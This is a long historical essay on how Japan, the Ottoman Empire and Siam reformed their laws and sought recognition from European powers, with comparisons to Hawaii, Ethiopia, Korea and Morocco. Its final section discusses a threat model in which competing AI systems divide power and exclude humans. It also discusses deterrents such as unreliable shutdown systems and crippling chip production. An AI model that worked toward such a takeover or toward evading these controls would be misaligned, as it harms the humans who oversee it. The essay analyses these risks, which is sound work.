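By the end of 1926, Turkey was a republic that had exiled the sultan's family, and its couples married under a code translated from Swiss law. Japan still had its emperor and Siam its king, but their ministries, courts and armies followed European models. Whether these states had remained themselves depends on whether that meant keeping the same rulers, institutions or values. People in all three countries argued about this during the reforms, often with different kinds of continuity in mind.

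### Fukuzawa's means and end

Fukuzawa Yukichi made the best-known case for borrowing from the West in *An Outline of a Theory of Civilization* (1875). Seifert (2021), in *A Perspective for Japan*, quotes it at length. Fukuzawa ranked Europe and the United States as civilized, Turkey, China and Japan as semi-developed, and Africa and Australia as primitive. He saw these as stages a country could pass through, and called the West civilized only by the standards of his own time.

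Fukuzawa Yukichi wanted Japan to adopt the spirit of Western civilization before its outward forms, and asked whether a Western haircut or a taste for meat made a man civilized. He thought the old order had taught every Japanese to bow to his superiors and bully those below him. He had grown up in a family of minor samurai and still resented the way higher-ranking samurai had looked down on them.

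Fukuzawa did not idealize the Western powers. He described how Britain let Indians compete for government posts but held the examinations in London, in English, with an age limit that ruled out many able candidates. He wanted Western civilization as a means for Japan to avoid falling under foreign rule as India had, and wrote that "national independence is the goal."

In the chapter translated as *Western Civilization as Our Goal*, Fukuzawa argued that the essence of a nation was its *kokutai*, or national polity. As Shahabuddin explains, he distinguished this from the imperial bloodline and from who held power. In his view, Japan had kept its polity through many changes of government and would keep it as long as the nation stayed sovereign, so it could give up old customs. He also assured loyalists that Western civilization would increase the prestige of the imperial line.

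Some of his contemporaries found the change much less orderly. The army officer Torio Koyata, who had worked towards a unified imperial army to protect the country's independence, then complained that "suddenly everything had to be in the Western manner".

### The national essence

By the late 1880s Inoue Kaoru's balls for foreign guests had made Westernization look undignified, and younger writers attacked it. In 1888 Miyake Setsurei, Shiga Shigetaka and others founded the Seikyōsha, a society whose magazine called for preserving Japan's "national essence". The next year Kuga Katsunan started *Nippon*, the newspaper that printed Ōkuma's treaty terms.

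These critics did not want to return to the old order. Shiga had studied science at an agricultural college, and Kuga accepted Western ideas of liberty and rights where they would benefit Japan. Miyake argued that each nation served humanity best by developing its own talents. But they struggled to define the national essence. Shiga looked for it partly in the Japanese landscape, which offered little guidance for making laws.

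### Would the civil code destroy loyalty?

Hozumi Yatsuka, a professor of constitutional law in Tokyo, gave a much more definite answer. He attacked Boissonade's civil code with the slogan that when the code appeared, loyalty and filial piety would perish. Chen's *Family Law as a Repository of Volksgeist* sets out the argument behind the slogan.

Hozumi held that Japan rested on ancestor worship, which needed the "house", a family line that outlasted its living members. The head of the house represented its ancestors, and the emperor represented the Sun Goddess, the ancestor of the imperial line. Obedience to a father and loyalty to the throne therefore had the same source, and Hozumi believed that a legal code built on individuals and contracts would weaken both. He thought Christian marriage cold because it rested on affection between two people and did not exist to continue a family.

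He objected, for example, to an article that gave people a legal right to support from their relatives. He regarded support as a moral duty and expected people to neglect it once they learned to do only what the law required. He also warned that unlimited freedom of contract would let the strong prey on the weak and eventually bring socialism.

The code's defenders replied that it already protected Japanese custom. Under it, the head of the house owned the family property, marriages required his consent, and the eldest son inherited his position. Chen notes that these compromises drew some of the heaviest criticism, because the code combined them with individual property rights for other family members, including wives.

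Hozumi's own argument drew heavily on European ideas. He had studied in Germany for five years and admired Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the jurist who had opposed a French-style code for Germany because he believed that law grows out of a people as its language does. The family tradition Hozumi defended, the strict "house", belonged mainly to the samurai, a small part of the Japanese population. Some villagers divided property equally or left it to the youngest child, and peasants could not take surnames until the 1870s.

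Fukuzawa also wanted to postpone the code, although he cared little for Hozumi's reasons. According to *Yukichi Fukuzawa and the Civil Code Controversy* (Takada, 2025), he disliked the government's habit of having foreigners draft laws and then imposing translations that the public could not understand. He thought politicians were using the codes to win new treaties, and that this would invite foreign governments to interfere in Japanese legislation. Fukuzawa feared that Japan would lose control over its own laws, while Hozumi feared for the Japanese family.

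The replacement code of 1898 was just as technical and foreign in form but caused no major controversy. Hozumi's elder brother Nobushige, one of its three drafters, believed that legal science was universal but that family law depended on national character. The new code gave the family and inheritance separate books and made the samurai house the model for everyone. Japanese merchants could therefore use a largely European law of contract while the state presented its family law as ancient and Japanese.

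### Namık Kemal's Islamic constitution

Ottoman writers faced a related problem, but they already had a developed body of religious law that was supposed to bind rulers. Namık Kemal, a poet and journalist, argued from exile in the late 1860s that the Tanzimat ministers had imported European laws while freeing themselves from the restraints of Islamic law. He wanted a parliament and thought that Islam required one.

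Kemal's argument began with the oath of allegiance by which the Muslim community accepted a ruler. He interpreted this as a contract, so a ruler who broke its terms lost his right to obedience. The Koran also told the Prophet to consult his followers, and Kemal took this as authority for an elected assembly. He was willing to borrow the details, and recommended the French constitution of 1852 as a model. He later helped to draft the Ottoman constitution of 1876.

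Şerif Mardin pointed out in *The Genesis of Young Ottoman Thought* (1962) that in this theory the people's representatives cannot be sovereign in the way European liberals meant, because God has already laid down the law. Kemal had reason to accept that limit, because he wanted a law that ministers such as Ali and Fuad could not rewrite. His theory was weaker as a basis for equal citizenship, since Christians and Jews would have to accept a constitution justified by Muslim scripture.

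### Gökalp's two categories

The sociologist Ziya Gökalp thought the Tanzimat had failed because it left the empire with two kinds of court and two kinds of school, one religious and one European. In essays from the 1910s and in *The Principles of Turkism* (1923), he distinguished a nation's culture from the civilization it shared with others. He defined culture as the feelings, morals, language and art that grew up unplanned within one people, and civilization as the knowledge and techniques that people developed deliberately and could pass to other nations.

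Gökalp, for example, regarded the music of the Ottoman court as part of an Eastern civilization inherited from Byzantium, and the songs of Anatolian villagers as Turkish culture. He therefore wanted composers to abandon court music and arrange the village songs with European harmony. By this reasoning, Turks could discard much of what their rulers had valued for centuries and describe the change as a return to their own culture.

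The distinction is useful for things like railways and rhyme, but much harder to apply to marriage. Hozumi considered family law central to the nation's character, whereas the Turkish republic imported its family law from Switzerland. Gökalp could justify equality for women, a European demand, as a lost Turkish custom because he believed that the ancient Turks had practised it. But if a reformer can find almost any rule he wants in the remote past, the distinction is little help in deciding what a country should keep.

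Some Westernizers rejected the division. In 1913 Abdullah Cevdet, a physician who edited the journal *İçtihat*, wrote that there was only one civilization, the European, and that Turks had to take it "with both its roses and its thorns". The same year his journal published Kılıçzade Hakkı's description of a dream in which the government had closed the dervish lodges and replaced the fez. The Turkish republic did both in 1925 and adopted the Latin alphabet in 1928.

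In her *Editor's introduction* (2006) to a set of essays on Japan and Turkey, Selçuk Esenbel reports Selim Deringil's view that nineteenth-century Ottoman statesmen were calmer about the West than the Japanese were. Europe had always been part of their world, so they did not study it as an alien civilization, and they expected to add Western institutions to their own. Japan's leaders were more willing to destroy customs they thought backward. By the 1920s the positions had reversed. Turkey had given up its dynasty and was changing its family law and script, while Japan kept all three.

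### Siwilai

The Siamese borrowed the English word "civilized" as *siwilai*. Thongchai Winichakul's *The Quest for "Siwilai"* opens with a lecture that Prince Bhidayalongkorn gave in December 1932, six months after the revolution that ended absolute monarchy. The prince observed that people argued about whether Siam was *siwilai*, and compared it with England, Haiti or Tibet, without knowing what the word required. He disputed the common assumption that it meant wealth, power, territory or monogamy.

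Winichakul argues that the Siamese elite pursued *siwilai* for more than protection against Europe. Siam had long been an overlord to smaller states, and its rulers wanted to confirm their rank under new standards. They accepted that Europe stood above them, but they wrote about villagers and forest peoples the way Europeans wrote about Asians. In *Siam Mapped* (1994) he goes further and treats Bangkok as a competitor of Britain and France for the lands of minor rulers, not simply as a victim of the European powers.

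King Chulalongkorn chose carefully which parts of European civilization to adopt. In 1885 a group of princes and officials, several of them serving in Europe, petitioned him for a constitutional monarchy, arguing that it would protect Siam from colonization. He declined. In 1903 he compared applying European political ideas in Siam to growing rice with a manual for wheat. The comparison was reasonable, but rejecting those ideas also protected his own power. He had readily used European-style ministries and maps to extend that power into the provinces.

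Siamese law also continued to allow polygamy, contrary to the standard of civilization, but Britain and France still signed the treaties of 1925. Siam did not limit men to one legal wife until the family code of 1935.

### What survived, and who paid

| State | Rulers | Institutions | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | The imperial dynasty stayed, but the shogun and the feudal lords lost power | The government rebuilt nearly all of them | Loyalty and ancestor worship, reshaped into a national creed |
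| Ottoman Empire, later Turkey | The dynasty fell, but many Ottoman officers and officials ran the republic | The republic replaced the sultanate, caliphate and religious courts | Most people remained Muslim, but religious law lost its force |
| Siam | The dynasty stayed, with absolute power until 1932 | Ministries and appointed governors replaced much of the old order | Buddhism and reverence for the king |

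Hozumi's theory made Japan's mixture of old and new look consistent. According to Columbia University Libraries' *Jewels in Her Crown*, he distinguished the form of the state, which depended on who was sovereign and never changed, from the form of government, which could be absolute or constitutional. On this view, a parliament did not threaten Japan's identity as long as the emperor was sovereign. But emperors had rarely governed for most of the previous seven centuries, and Fukuzawa had pointed out in 1875 that few Japanese had any experience of the imperial family. The old dynasty therefore had a largely new place in ordinary people's lives.

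The people who decided what to preserve were seldom those who suffered most from the changes. Japanese villagers had to pay a new land tax in money and send their sons to the army, and in 1873 some rioted against conscription. The samurai lost their stipends, and their last large rebellion failed in 1877. Women in ordinary families came under household rules that many of their grandmothers had not lived under.

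Siam's provinces suffered heavily from the reforms. In 1901 and 1902, as Bangkok tightened its hold, villagers in the north-east followed holy men who promised a new age. Government troops killed about two hundred of them in one engagement. In 1902 Bangkok also put down a revolt in the northern town of Phrae and imprisoned the Malay ruler of Patani, who had resisted its control.

The Turkish republic suppressed a Kurdish revolt in 1925 whose leader, Sheikh Said, wanted to restore Islamic law. The following February it hanged the religious scholar İskilipli Atıf, who had written a pamphlet against European hats before the government made them compulsory. Women gained equal rights in divorce and inheritance, and Esenbel notes that the "modern woman" became a much more important political symbol in Turkey than in Japan. Most Turkish women did not live like the woman in that symbol, though. In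 1960 only 39 per cent of Turks could read, compared with 98 per cent of Japanese.

### Zarakol on stigma

Ayşe Zarakol, a scholar of international relations, argues in *After Defeat* (2011) that joining European international society caused psychological harm that outlasted the unequal treaties. She draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who observed that stigma hurts most when the stigmatized person shares the standards of those who look down on him. An Ottoman sultan who considered Europeans infidels could lose a war to them without feeling backward. But once his successors believed in the European scale of progress, they had to rank themselves below the Europeans who had designed it.

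Ayşe Zarakol's main cases are Turkey after the First World War, Japan after 1945 and Russia after the Cold War. She argues that each state, after its defeat, chose a strategy largely to recover its standing in Western eyes. She also uses stigma to explain why Turkey denies the Armenian genocide and why Japan has found it so hard to apologize for its wartime conduct, since an admission would seem to confirm the old charge of barbarism.

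Reformers' own writings give her considerable support. In his 1885 article on leaving Asia, Fukuzawa warned that "those with bad companions cannot avoid bad reputation", meaning China and Korea. Gökalp complained that Europeans now accepted the Japanese as equals but still saw the Turks as Asiatic, and took this as proof that Turkey had not yet properly adopted European civilization. Western advisers could reinforce the feeling. When Itō Hirobumi went to Europe in the early 1880s to study constitutions, the Prussian jurist Rudolf von Gneist suggested that a constitution might be meaningless in Japan, because it needed a certain level of culture to be more than decorated paper.

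However, shame is often hard to distinguish from prudence. Prince Charoon was furious in 1918 when the French treated Siamese soldiers like Vietnamese, but France ruled Vietnam, so this treatment could also weaken Siam's claim to independence. Denial of atrocities is uncertain evidence of shame too, since states that never faced the standard of civilization have also refused to admit them.

Shahabuddin argues instead that Japanese thinkers remade the standard as they used it, much as they had earlier remade China's claim to be the centre of civilization. In the eighteenth century, for example, the scholar Motoori Norinaga argued that other countries should honour Japan because it had kept a single imperial line while Chinese dynasties kept overthrowing one another. Fukuzawa and his successors similarly adapted the European standard, first to defend Japan and then to justify empire.

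This shows that the Japanese were not merely obedient pupils, but it does not refute Zarakol. A government can feel both inferior to Britain and superior to Korea, and feeling inferior may make feeling superior more attractive. Remaking the standard in this way also kept the ranking of peoples and moved Japan up within it.

The dispute over family law is better evidence that outsiders could change the terms. Savigny had used the idea of a people's spirit against French law in Germany, and Hozumi used it against a French code in Japan. According to Chen, liberal Taiwanese nationalists adopted the same argument to resist Japanese family law after Japan took Taiwan.

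## What secured recognition: the historians' dispute

Japan, Siam and Turkey all rewrote their laws along European lines, and by 1939 none of them had foreign courts on its soil. Historians and political scientists disagree about whether the new laws earned them recognition. Each of their six main explanations implies a different pattern of success and failure.

- Gerrit Gong thinks that outsiders gained entry by meeting the standard of civilization. If he is right, thorough reformers should have won full membership, and countries that did not reform should have stayed outside.
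- Kayaoglu narrows the test to law. Western states should have closed their consular courts once a country had a single legal system run by the state, whatever its customs or the size of its army.
- On a military view, a country recovered its rights when the powers could no longer enforce theirs against it. Its legal codes should have made little difference.
- Others point to rivalry among the powers. A weak country should have survived as long as two strong ones each preferred its independence to the other's control, and fallen once they settled their quarrel.
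- Englehart credits elites, such as Siam's princes, who persuaded European rulers that they were civilized people. Countries with such envoys should have done better than equally weak countries without them.
- Becker Lorca (2010), in *Universal International Law*, credits non-Western jurists who learned European international law and used it to argue for equality. Success should then have depended largely on legal skill.

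### Who had to accept consular courts

Kayaoglu points out that consular courts did not appear everywhere Europeans traded under a weak government, as they should have if strong states simply took legal privileges from weak ones. European merchants in Latin America complained of lawless local courts, much as merchants in Asia did, and European navies could reach both continents, but the powers never imposed their courts on a Latin American state.

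Belgium, Greece and Switzerland obtained such rights in the Ottoman Empire or China, although they could hardly have won them by force. The Ottoman Empire was far stronger than its small Balkan neighbours and had an interest in their Muslim minorities, but it never claimed the right to try Muslims there. Kayaoglu concludes that the division was between Western and non-Western states, not between strong and weak ones.

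One reply is that the small Western states relied on the large ones to protect their privileges. Kayaoglu asks why Britain would defend the privileges of Greek merchants who competed with its own merchants. It may have done so because the Ottomans could have used any concession by Greece as a precedent against everyone else. Even then, the powers would have had to think of themselves and Greece as one group with a shared claim, which is Kayaoglu's point.

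Kayaoglu's distinction between Western and non-Western states holds less well in East Asia. He treats Japan as the only non-Western state to obtain consular courts, and says it effectively did so in China and Korea only after the foreign courts in Japan had closed. But Japan secured jurisdiction over its subjects in Korea in 1876, and China did the same in 1882. Neither was yet a full member of European international society, but both were stronger than Korea. Ideas about civilization explain fairly well which countries had to accept Western courts, but non-Western governments could take the same privilege when they had the power.

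### Law codes and battleships in 1894

Kayaoglu's own explanation does not easily fit the date of Japan's treaty with Britain. Hymans (2014), in *Why Recognize?*, points out that Britain signed in July 1894, although in March the Japanese had acknowledged that their work on the codes was "in a backward state". Britain kept no right to review the finished codes or to back out if it found them inadequate. In 1889 the diplomat Sir Ernest Satow had written privately to a colleague that Britain should go on saying, "Show us first your codes." In 1895 the Dutch prime minister still doubted whether Britain had been prudent to surrender so completely.

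Hymans thinks British officials did apply a standard, but mainly to decide which countries were eligible. In the 1820s the foreign secretary, George Canning, asked whether each new Latin American republic had publicly declared its independence from Spain, could defend itself, had its people's confidence and had abolished the slave trade. His successors kept using much the same test.

British officials considered a country's laws and courts when deciding whether to give up treaty privileges in Asia. By the early 1880s the diplomat Ernest Satow thought that Japan was on its way to full sovereignty. When he later became Britain's representative in Siam, he considered revising its treaty too, but decided that Siamese courts were not ready. In an 1889 note, the Foreign Office explained that Britain could give up its courts in Japan but keep those in China, because China would not change its laws.

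In Hymans's view, self-interest then determined when an eligible country received recognition. In February 1893 the Japanese navy obtained funding for its first two battleships, which would cost about £1 million each. Together, that was well over half the value of Britain's average annual exports to Japan. French shipbuilders had taken much of Japan's business in the late 1880s. In May 1893 William Kirkwood, a British lawyer, warned the politician George Curzon that Japan, angry over the sinking of the Chishima, might place these orders with France.

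That winter Japan invited selected British firms to bid, and in January 1894 the Foreign Office agreed to restart the treaty talks. Japan concluded the contracts with Armstrong's and the Thames Iron Works at the end of May and in early June. Britain signed the treaty on 16 July.

Hymans found no document in which either government linked the ships to the treaty. He argues that British diplomats thought it undignified to solicit orders and would probably not have put such a bargain in writing. France and Germany were less reluctant to seek orders. In April 1896 France and Japan secretly agreed to exchange ships for recognition, an agreement that appears only in the French records. Japan ordered a cruiser and four torpedo boats in June, and the two countries completed their treaty in August. Germany signed its treaty in April and also received an order for a cruiser.

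The French bargain makes a British one plausible but does not prove there was one. The Japanese navy had long modelled itself on Britain's and might have bought British battleships anyway. Britain also had a reason to negotiate that was unrelated to shipbuilding, since Francis Bertie feared that Japan might cancel the old treaty. Hymans doubts that this threat was decisive, because when the Japanese negotiator tried to use it, Lord Kimberley lectured him on the sanctity of treaties. But Britain could have refused to negotiate under an open threat and still preferred a new treaty to a crisis.

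In both accounts, Japan had something besides good laws to bargain with. Britain's treatment of China suggests that such bargaining power was not enough without reform. In November 1893 British ministers told two shipbuilders, including Armstrong's, that China might order cruisers. The ministers wanted those orders too, but they did not offer to close Britain's courts in China.

### Jurists and their bargaining position

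Becker Lorca argues that European expansion alone did not make international law universal. In his account, jurists from Japan, the Ottoman Empire and Latin America reinterpreted its main ideas, including sovereignty and the standard of civilization, until those ideas supported equality for their own states. *The Particularistic Universalism of International Law in the Nineteenth Century* (2010), a reply to his article, contrasts this account with Onuma Yasuaki's view that Western states imposed their law as the Chinese and Islamic legal orders collapsed.

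Becker Lorca, in *Mestizo International Law*, opens with the Frankfurt conference of 1878, where the Japanese diplomat Ueno Kagenori spoke alongside Guo Songtao, China's minister to Britain and France. Both hoped that international law would help their countries escape the unequal treaties. David Dudley Field, an American law reformer, answered that consular courts had to remain until there was "something like a parity of civilisation". He said that Japan had crucified people until recently and that he had seen torture in China. Ueno did not dispute that there was a standard, but he denied that Japan still fell short of it. He replied that Japan had abolished crucifixion and was quickly adopting Western ideas.

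Ueno and Guo appealed to the same law before the same audience, but the foreign courts in Japan closed 21 years later and those in China 65 years later. China had few international lawyers in the 1890s, which fits Becker Lorca's argument. But it later had very good ones, such as Wellington Koo, who studied at Columbia University, advised the Chinese delegation at Paris in 1919 and eventually became a judge of the International Court of Justice. Becker Lorca himself notes that Chinese lawyers did not manage to end the unequal treaties until the Second World War.

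In *Agency, Universality, and the Politics of International Legal History*, Özsu (2010) explains such differences by the bargaining position of the state a lawyer served. Alexander Karatheodori, the chief Ottoman negotiator at Berlin in 1878, knew international law well, but Russia had just defeated the Ottomans and he could do little to limit their losses. Japan's negotiators could obtain a free hand in Korea in 1905 because Japan had beaten Russia.

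Özsu also questions whether these jurists were working for equality in general. Turkish lawyers who attacked the capitulations were defending Ottoman independence, but they also wanted to limit the growing wealth of the sultan's Christian subjects, whom these privileges favoured over Muslim merchants. Japanese jurists could use the law to place China below Japan, as they had during the war of 1894–95.

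Becker Lorca's argument better explains the slow change in legal doctrine. He ends his history with the Montevideo Convention of 1933, in which American states defined statehood by formal tests such as territory and government, without mentioning civilization. After that, jurists had less basis for arguing that a functioning state was not civilized enough. But Italy invaded Ethiopia, a member of the League of Nations, within two years, and the foreign courts in China lasted another ten.

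### The problem of studying survivors

Even if Japan, Siam and Turkey all reformed their law, a historian could safely conclude that reform preserved them only if the countries that lost their independence had not reformed. A historian who studies only the survivors cannot know this. Englehart similarly complains that Gong describes the treaties that recognized Siam but does not explain why many others that sought recognition failed to get it.

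Kayaoglu lists sixteen territories where Britain once had consular jurisdiction and explains how it ended in each. Britain gave it up through negotiation in Japan, Turkey, Iran, Thailand and China. In the other eleven, a colonial power occupied the territory or made it a protectorate, and the other states with consular courts then gave up their claims. These were Algeria, Tunisia, Zanzibar, Tonga, Madagascar, Samoa, the Congo, Korea, Morocco, Tripoli and Egypt.

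Some of the sixteen were not independent countries seeking admission. Tripoli, for example, was an Ottoman province, and the Congo belonged to the king of the Belgians before Belgium took it over in 1908. The list therefore cannot be used to estimate a country's odds of success, though it does show how unusual the five negotiated cases were. Kayaoglu chose three of those five, Japan, the Ottoman Empire and China, for detailed study.

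This matters much more for the inference that legal reform kept a country safe than for his question of why Western states gave up their courts when no conqueror had replaced them.

By the end of 1914 British jurisdiction had ended in twelve of the territories, but only Japan had ended it by negotiation. The other four negotiated endings came between 1923 and 1943. After the First World War the powers were weaker, annexation was harder to justify, and the United States and Soviet Russia had already given up some of their own privileges. Siam, Turkey, Iran and China may have benefited as much from surviving until then as from their legal codes.

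### Hawaii, recognized and annexed

Hawaii, which is not among Kayaoglu's sixteen, is a hard test of Gong's explanation because it met the standard so early. In December 1842 President John Tyler told Congress that its government was "just emerging from a state of barbarism" but seemed just and peaceful. His message is in the Senate Committee on Indian Affairs' *Acknowledging the 100th Anniversary of the January 17, 1893 Overthrow* (1993). Tyler said that the United States wanted no exclusive control over the islands and would object if another power tried to take them. Five-sixths of the vessels that called there each year were American.

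In November 1843 Britain and France recognized Hawaii as an independent state and promised "never to take possession" of it, in a declaration quoted by MR Online. Gonschor, in *A Power in the World*, calls Hawaii the first non-Western state that the Western powers fully recognized as an equal. It had adopted a written constitution in 1840, half a century before Japan, and soon had published legal codes and a supreme court. According to Ka Wai Ola, it set up at least 110 consulates worldwide. In 1887 King Kalākaua's government signed a treaty of confederation with Samoa, as a first step towards a union of Pacific islands that could resist colonial rule.

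In January 1893 a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew Kalākaua's sister and successor, Queen Liliʻuokalani, after American sailors and marines had landed in Honolulu. The Senate committee acknowledged a century later that "citizens and agents of the United States" took part. President William McKinley wanted to annex the islands but lacked the Senate votes for a treaty. Teaching American History's *The Annexation of Hawaii* describes an October 1897 memorial in which Hawaiians quoted the Declaration of Independence against him. McKinley turned to a joint resolution, which needed only ordinary majorities in Congress, and signed it on 7 July 1898. Annexation ended an 1849 treaty that had promised "perpetual peace and amity".

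Recognition had some value for Hawaii. Ron Williams, the Hawaiian state archivist, credits the declaration of 1843 with protecting the kingdom for fifty years. But UK Parliament's *Declaration of Great Britain and France* lists only those two countries as parties, and the United States had not signed. Britain and France had promised not to take Hawaii themselves, but they had not promised to defend it from anyone else. Japan, which had many emigrants in the islands, protested against annexation in 1897 but withdrew the protest within months.

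Hawaii is also evidence against giving royal diplomacy too much credit. Kalākaua's rank won him a place of honour in London, but it could not prevent his sister's overthrow.

Gong's defenders can fairly answer that membership never guaranteed survival. Britain annexed the two Boer republics in southern Africa in 1900, although Christian settlers of European descent governed them. On this view, the standard still explains who counted as a member, but membership protected a state much less than reformers hoped.

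### Ethiopia, victorious and conquered

Ethiopia won recognition through military victory, although it had hardly any European-style law at the time and slavery was legal. In 1889 Emperor Menelik II signed a treaty with Italy. The Amharic text allowed him to communicate with other powers through Italy, but the Italian text required him to, which would have made Ethiopia a protectorate. Menelik repudiated the treaty, and in March 1896 his army destroyed an Italian force at Adwa. Italy recognized Ethiopia's full independence that October, and Britain and France soon sent missions to make their own treaties.

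Victory at Adwa secured Ethiopia's independence but not equal treatment. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy agreed how to protect their interests if Ethiopia broke up. In a treaty of 1908, twelve years after Adwa, Ethiopia accepted French jurisdiction over French citizens in the country until Ethiopian law conformed to Europe's. This was the kind of privilege that Japan had recently ended.

Ethiopia then also tried the legal route. It joined the League of Nations in 1923 after promising to act against slavery. In 1926 its regent, Ras Tafari, protested to the League about an agreement between Britain and Italy to support each other's economic demands on Ethiopia. Both governments assured the League that they would not coerce him. Becker Lorca includes Ras Tafari among the leaders who used international law in this way. In 1931, as Emperor Haile Selassie, he issued a constitution modelled on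 Japan's.

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. It had told the League that a country that still permitted slavery did not deserve membership, so an attacker could still invoke the old standard even after Ethiopia's admission. The League condemned Italy and imposed sanctions, but left out oil because Britain and France still hoped to keep Italy on their side against Germany. Italian forces used poison gas and took Addis Ababa in May 1936. Haile Selassie returned in 1941 with the help of British troops, after Italy had entered the war against Britain.

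### Eight countries compared

The table adds China, Korea and Morocco to the cases of Hawaii and Ethiopia. A rival patron here means a power with its own reasons to stop another power from taking the country.

| Country | Legal reform | Arms | Rival patrons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Extensive by 1894 | Strong enough to make coercion costly | Several powers, none in control of the region | Independent; foreign courts closed in 1899 |
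| Siam | Gradual, complete in 1935 | Weak | Britain and France | Independent, but lost outlying land; recovered full jurisdiction in the late 1930s |
| Ottoman Empire, later Turkey | Extensive from the 1850s | Weak against great powers, but victorious in 1922 | Several until 1914 | Lost most of its territory; capitulations ended in 1923 |
| China | Mostly after 1900 | Large forces, repeated defeats | Several | Independent, but lost territory; foreign courts until 1943 |
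| Hawaii | Early and thorough | Almost none | Britain and France in the 1840s, none willing to act in the 1890s | Recognized in the 1840s; annexed in 1898 |
| Korea | Rapid from 1894 | Weak | China, then Russia, until 1905 | Annexed in 1910 |
| Morocco | Limited, mainly taxation | Weak | Britain until 1904, Germany until 1911 | Protectorate in 1912 |
| Ethiopia | Slight before the 1920s | Victorious in 1896, outmatched in 1935 | Britain and France, but not in 1935 | Recognized in 1896; conquered in 1936; restored in 1941 |

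Legal reform does not distinguish the countries that kept their independence from those that lost it. Hawaii, which lost its independence, had reformed more thoroughly by 1860 than Siam, which kept its own, had by 1900. Ethiopia survived in 1896 with very little reform. Military strength alone does not distinguish them either, since Siam had so little.

Hawaii, Korea, Morocco and Ethiopia lost their independence when they had neither an army strong enough to deter conquest nor a rival patron willing to act. Japan's agreements of 1905 and 1907 had removed Korea's possible protectors. France obtained British and German consent to its takeover of Morocco by agreeing not to obstruct Britain in Egypt and by giving Germany part of the French Congo. The Ottoman Empire was in the same danger in 1920, when several of its former protectors helped divide it, and Turkey survived because it still had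 an army.

This reading may rely on hindsight, because it is easy to say after a country has fallen that its patrons were not serious. That risk is smaller for Korea and Morocco, because rival powers agreed in writing to stand aside before those countries fell. The evidence for Hawaii is weaker, because Britain and France did nothing. Eight countries are also too few to test six explanations properly.

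However, no country in the table that had foreign courts regained jurisdiction over foreigners through legal reform alone. Japan also had a growing navy, Siam ceded land, Turkey had won a war, and China was fighting beside Britain and the United States when those two countries gave up their courts there in 1943. Ethiopia's experience suggests that victory was not always enough either.

In Hymans's two-step account, reform made a country eligible for recognition, and the powers' interests determined when it was granted. This fits Japan well and Siam fairly well, but it does not fit Turkey, because the powers gave way in 1923 while still insisting that Turkish courts were inadequate.

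### What equal treaties cost

Countries that did win equal treaties often had to give something in return. In a July 2026 post on the legal history blog ant e, Lucas Brang studies the treaties that China signed between 1921 and 1946 to replace its unequal ones. In November 1926 China cancelled its 1865 treaty with Belgium. It took advice from Nicolas Politis, who had supported the Ottomans in the dispute over Joris, and from Robert Lansing, who as American secretary of state had declined to discuss Siam's treaty at Paris. Belgium took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, but the two countries signed a new treaty in 1928, before the judges ruled.

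The new treaty described Belgium and China as perfectly equal, but Belgium would give up its special jurisdiction only as China gradually opened its interior to foreign residents and capital. Brang finds similar conditions in many of China's other new treaties, and argues that Siam and the Ottoman Empire also often accepted freer trade in exchange for formal equality. The Chinese government defended the exchange as a necessary evil, while the jurist Zhou Gengsheng called this kind of reciprocity a legal veil for neocolonial oppression. Belgian companies could use their new freedom in China, but few Chinese companies could do the same in Belgium.

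Zülâl Muslu, commenting on Brang's work and two related articles, argues that recognition and constraint "advanced together" and rejects the idea that countries passed from inequality to equality in stages. At the Algeciras conference of 1906, for example, the powers formally recognized the sovereignty of the sultan of Morocco and, in the same settlement, expanded European supervision of his finances and administration. Muslu gives the Ottoman Public Debt Administration as another example.

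The Japanese treaty of 1894 supports both sides of the dispute, since Japan opened its interior to foreigners and accepted limits on its tariff in return for jurisdiction over them. But some of these constraints were temporary. Japan was practically free of its tariff limits by 1912, Turkey's expired in 1929, and the limits that Siam accepted on certain British goods in 1925 were to last ten years. In Morocco, foreigners ran the new state bank and French and Spanish officers trained the port police, and the country became a protectorate six years after the Algeciras conference.

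## Could humans gain standing among AI systems by the same routes?

Korea and Morocco lost their independence after the powers competing over them reached agreements with one another. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks humans could face a similar danger from AI systems. He points out that the European powers fought one another constantly, yet divided much of the world between them more or less peacefully. He imagines a Native American prophet who tells his tribe to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power that protects European states from one another, and says this prophet would have been "disastrously wrong". Kokotajlo thinks AI systems with different designs, owners and goals might compete as fiercely as the European powers did and still make a deal that leaves humans out.

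Japan, Siam and the Ottoman Empire are the obvious reply to Kokotajlo's argument, because they did much of what the prophet advised and none of them became a colony. Kokotajlo's argument is published, while this reply is a limited inference from the three histories. Hawaii followed the same advice early and thoroughly, and the United States annexed it. Three survivors are also poor evidence of how likely survival was. The Ottoman case even supports Kokotajlo in one respect, because six great powers protested against the end of the capitulations in 1914 while five of them were at war with one another.

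Humans would gain standing if whoever held power treated human interests and agreements as binding. Some writers on AI propose strengthening humans, adapting the law, or making weaker parties useful to stronger ones that compete with each other. None of these proposals draws on the treaty revisions of Japan, Siam or the Ottoman Empire, so the comparisons with those countries are inferences.

### Enhancing human abilities

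By 1894 Japan's army and navy were strong enough that Britain could not easily enforce its treaty rights there. Humans might similarly try to become too capable for AI systems to overpower easily. They could select embryos or edit genes for higher intelligence, connect their brains to computers, or work with AI tools.

Biological enhancement would be very slow. A child conceived now would not reach adulthood until about 2045, while AI companies replace their best models within months. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and by the following July it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Japan took more than twenty years to get from the Iwakura mission to the British treaty, but it was catching up with countries whose people learned no faster than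 its own.

Brain interfaces might arrive sooner. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests that AI research could produce interfaces that greatly raise people's mental abilities. Salib and Goldstein think AIs would have an incentive to invest in this if it made human workers more useful to them, much as American firms invest in skills overseas. This is speculative, and implants so far have mainly helped paralysed people control computers. An interface might also leave its users dependent on whoever supplied and updated it. Japan, by contrast, bought its first battleships in Britain but then owned them and crewed them itself.

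AI tools are the quickest route, because a person's abilities grow whenever the tool improves. But a person who cannot judge the tool's output is only getting advice and has not become more capable.

Humans might not need to match AIs in power. Salib and Goldstein argue that it could be enough if attacking humans meant risking serious losses. A shutdown system that worked only some of the time would help, as would a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which they think would hurt AIs much more than people. Japan, similarly, needed only to make the use of force in its waters unattractive to Britain, not to match the whole Royal Navy.

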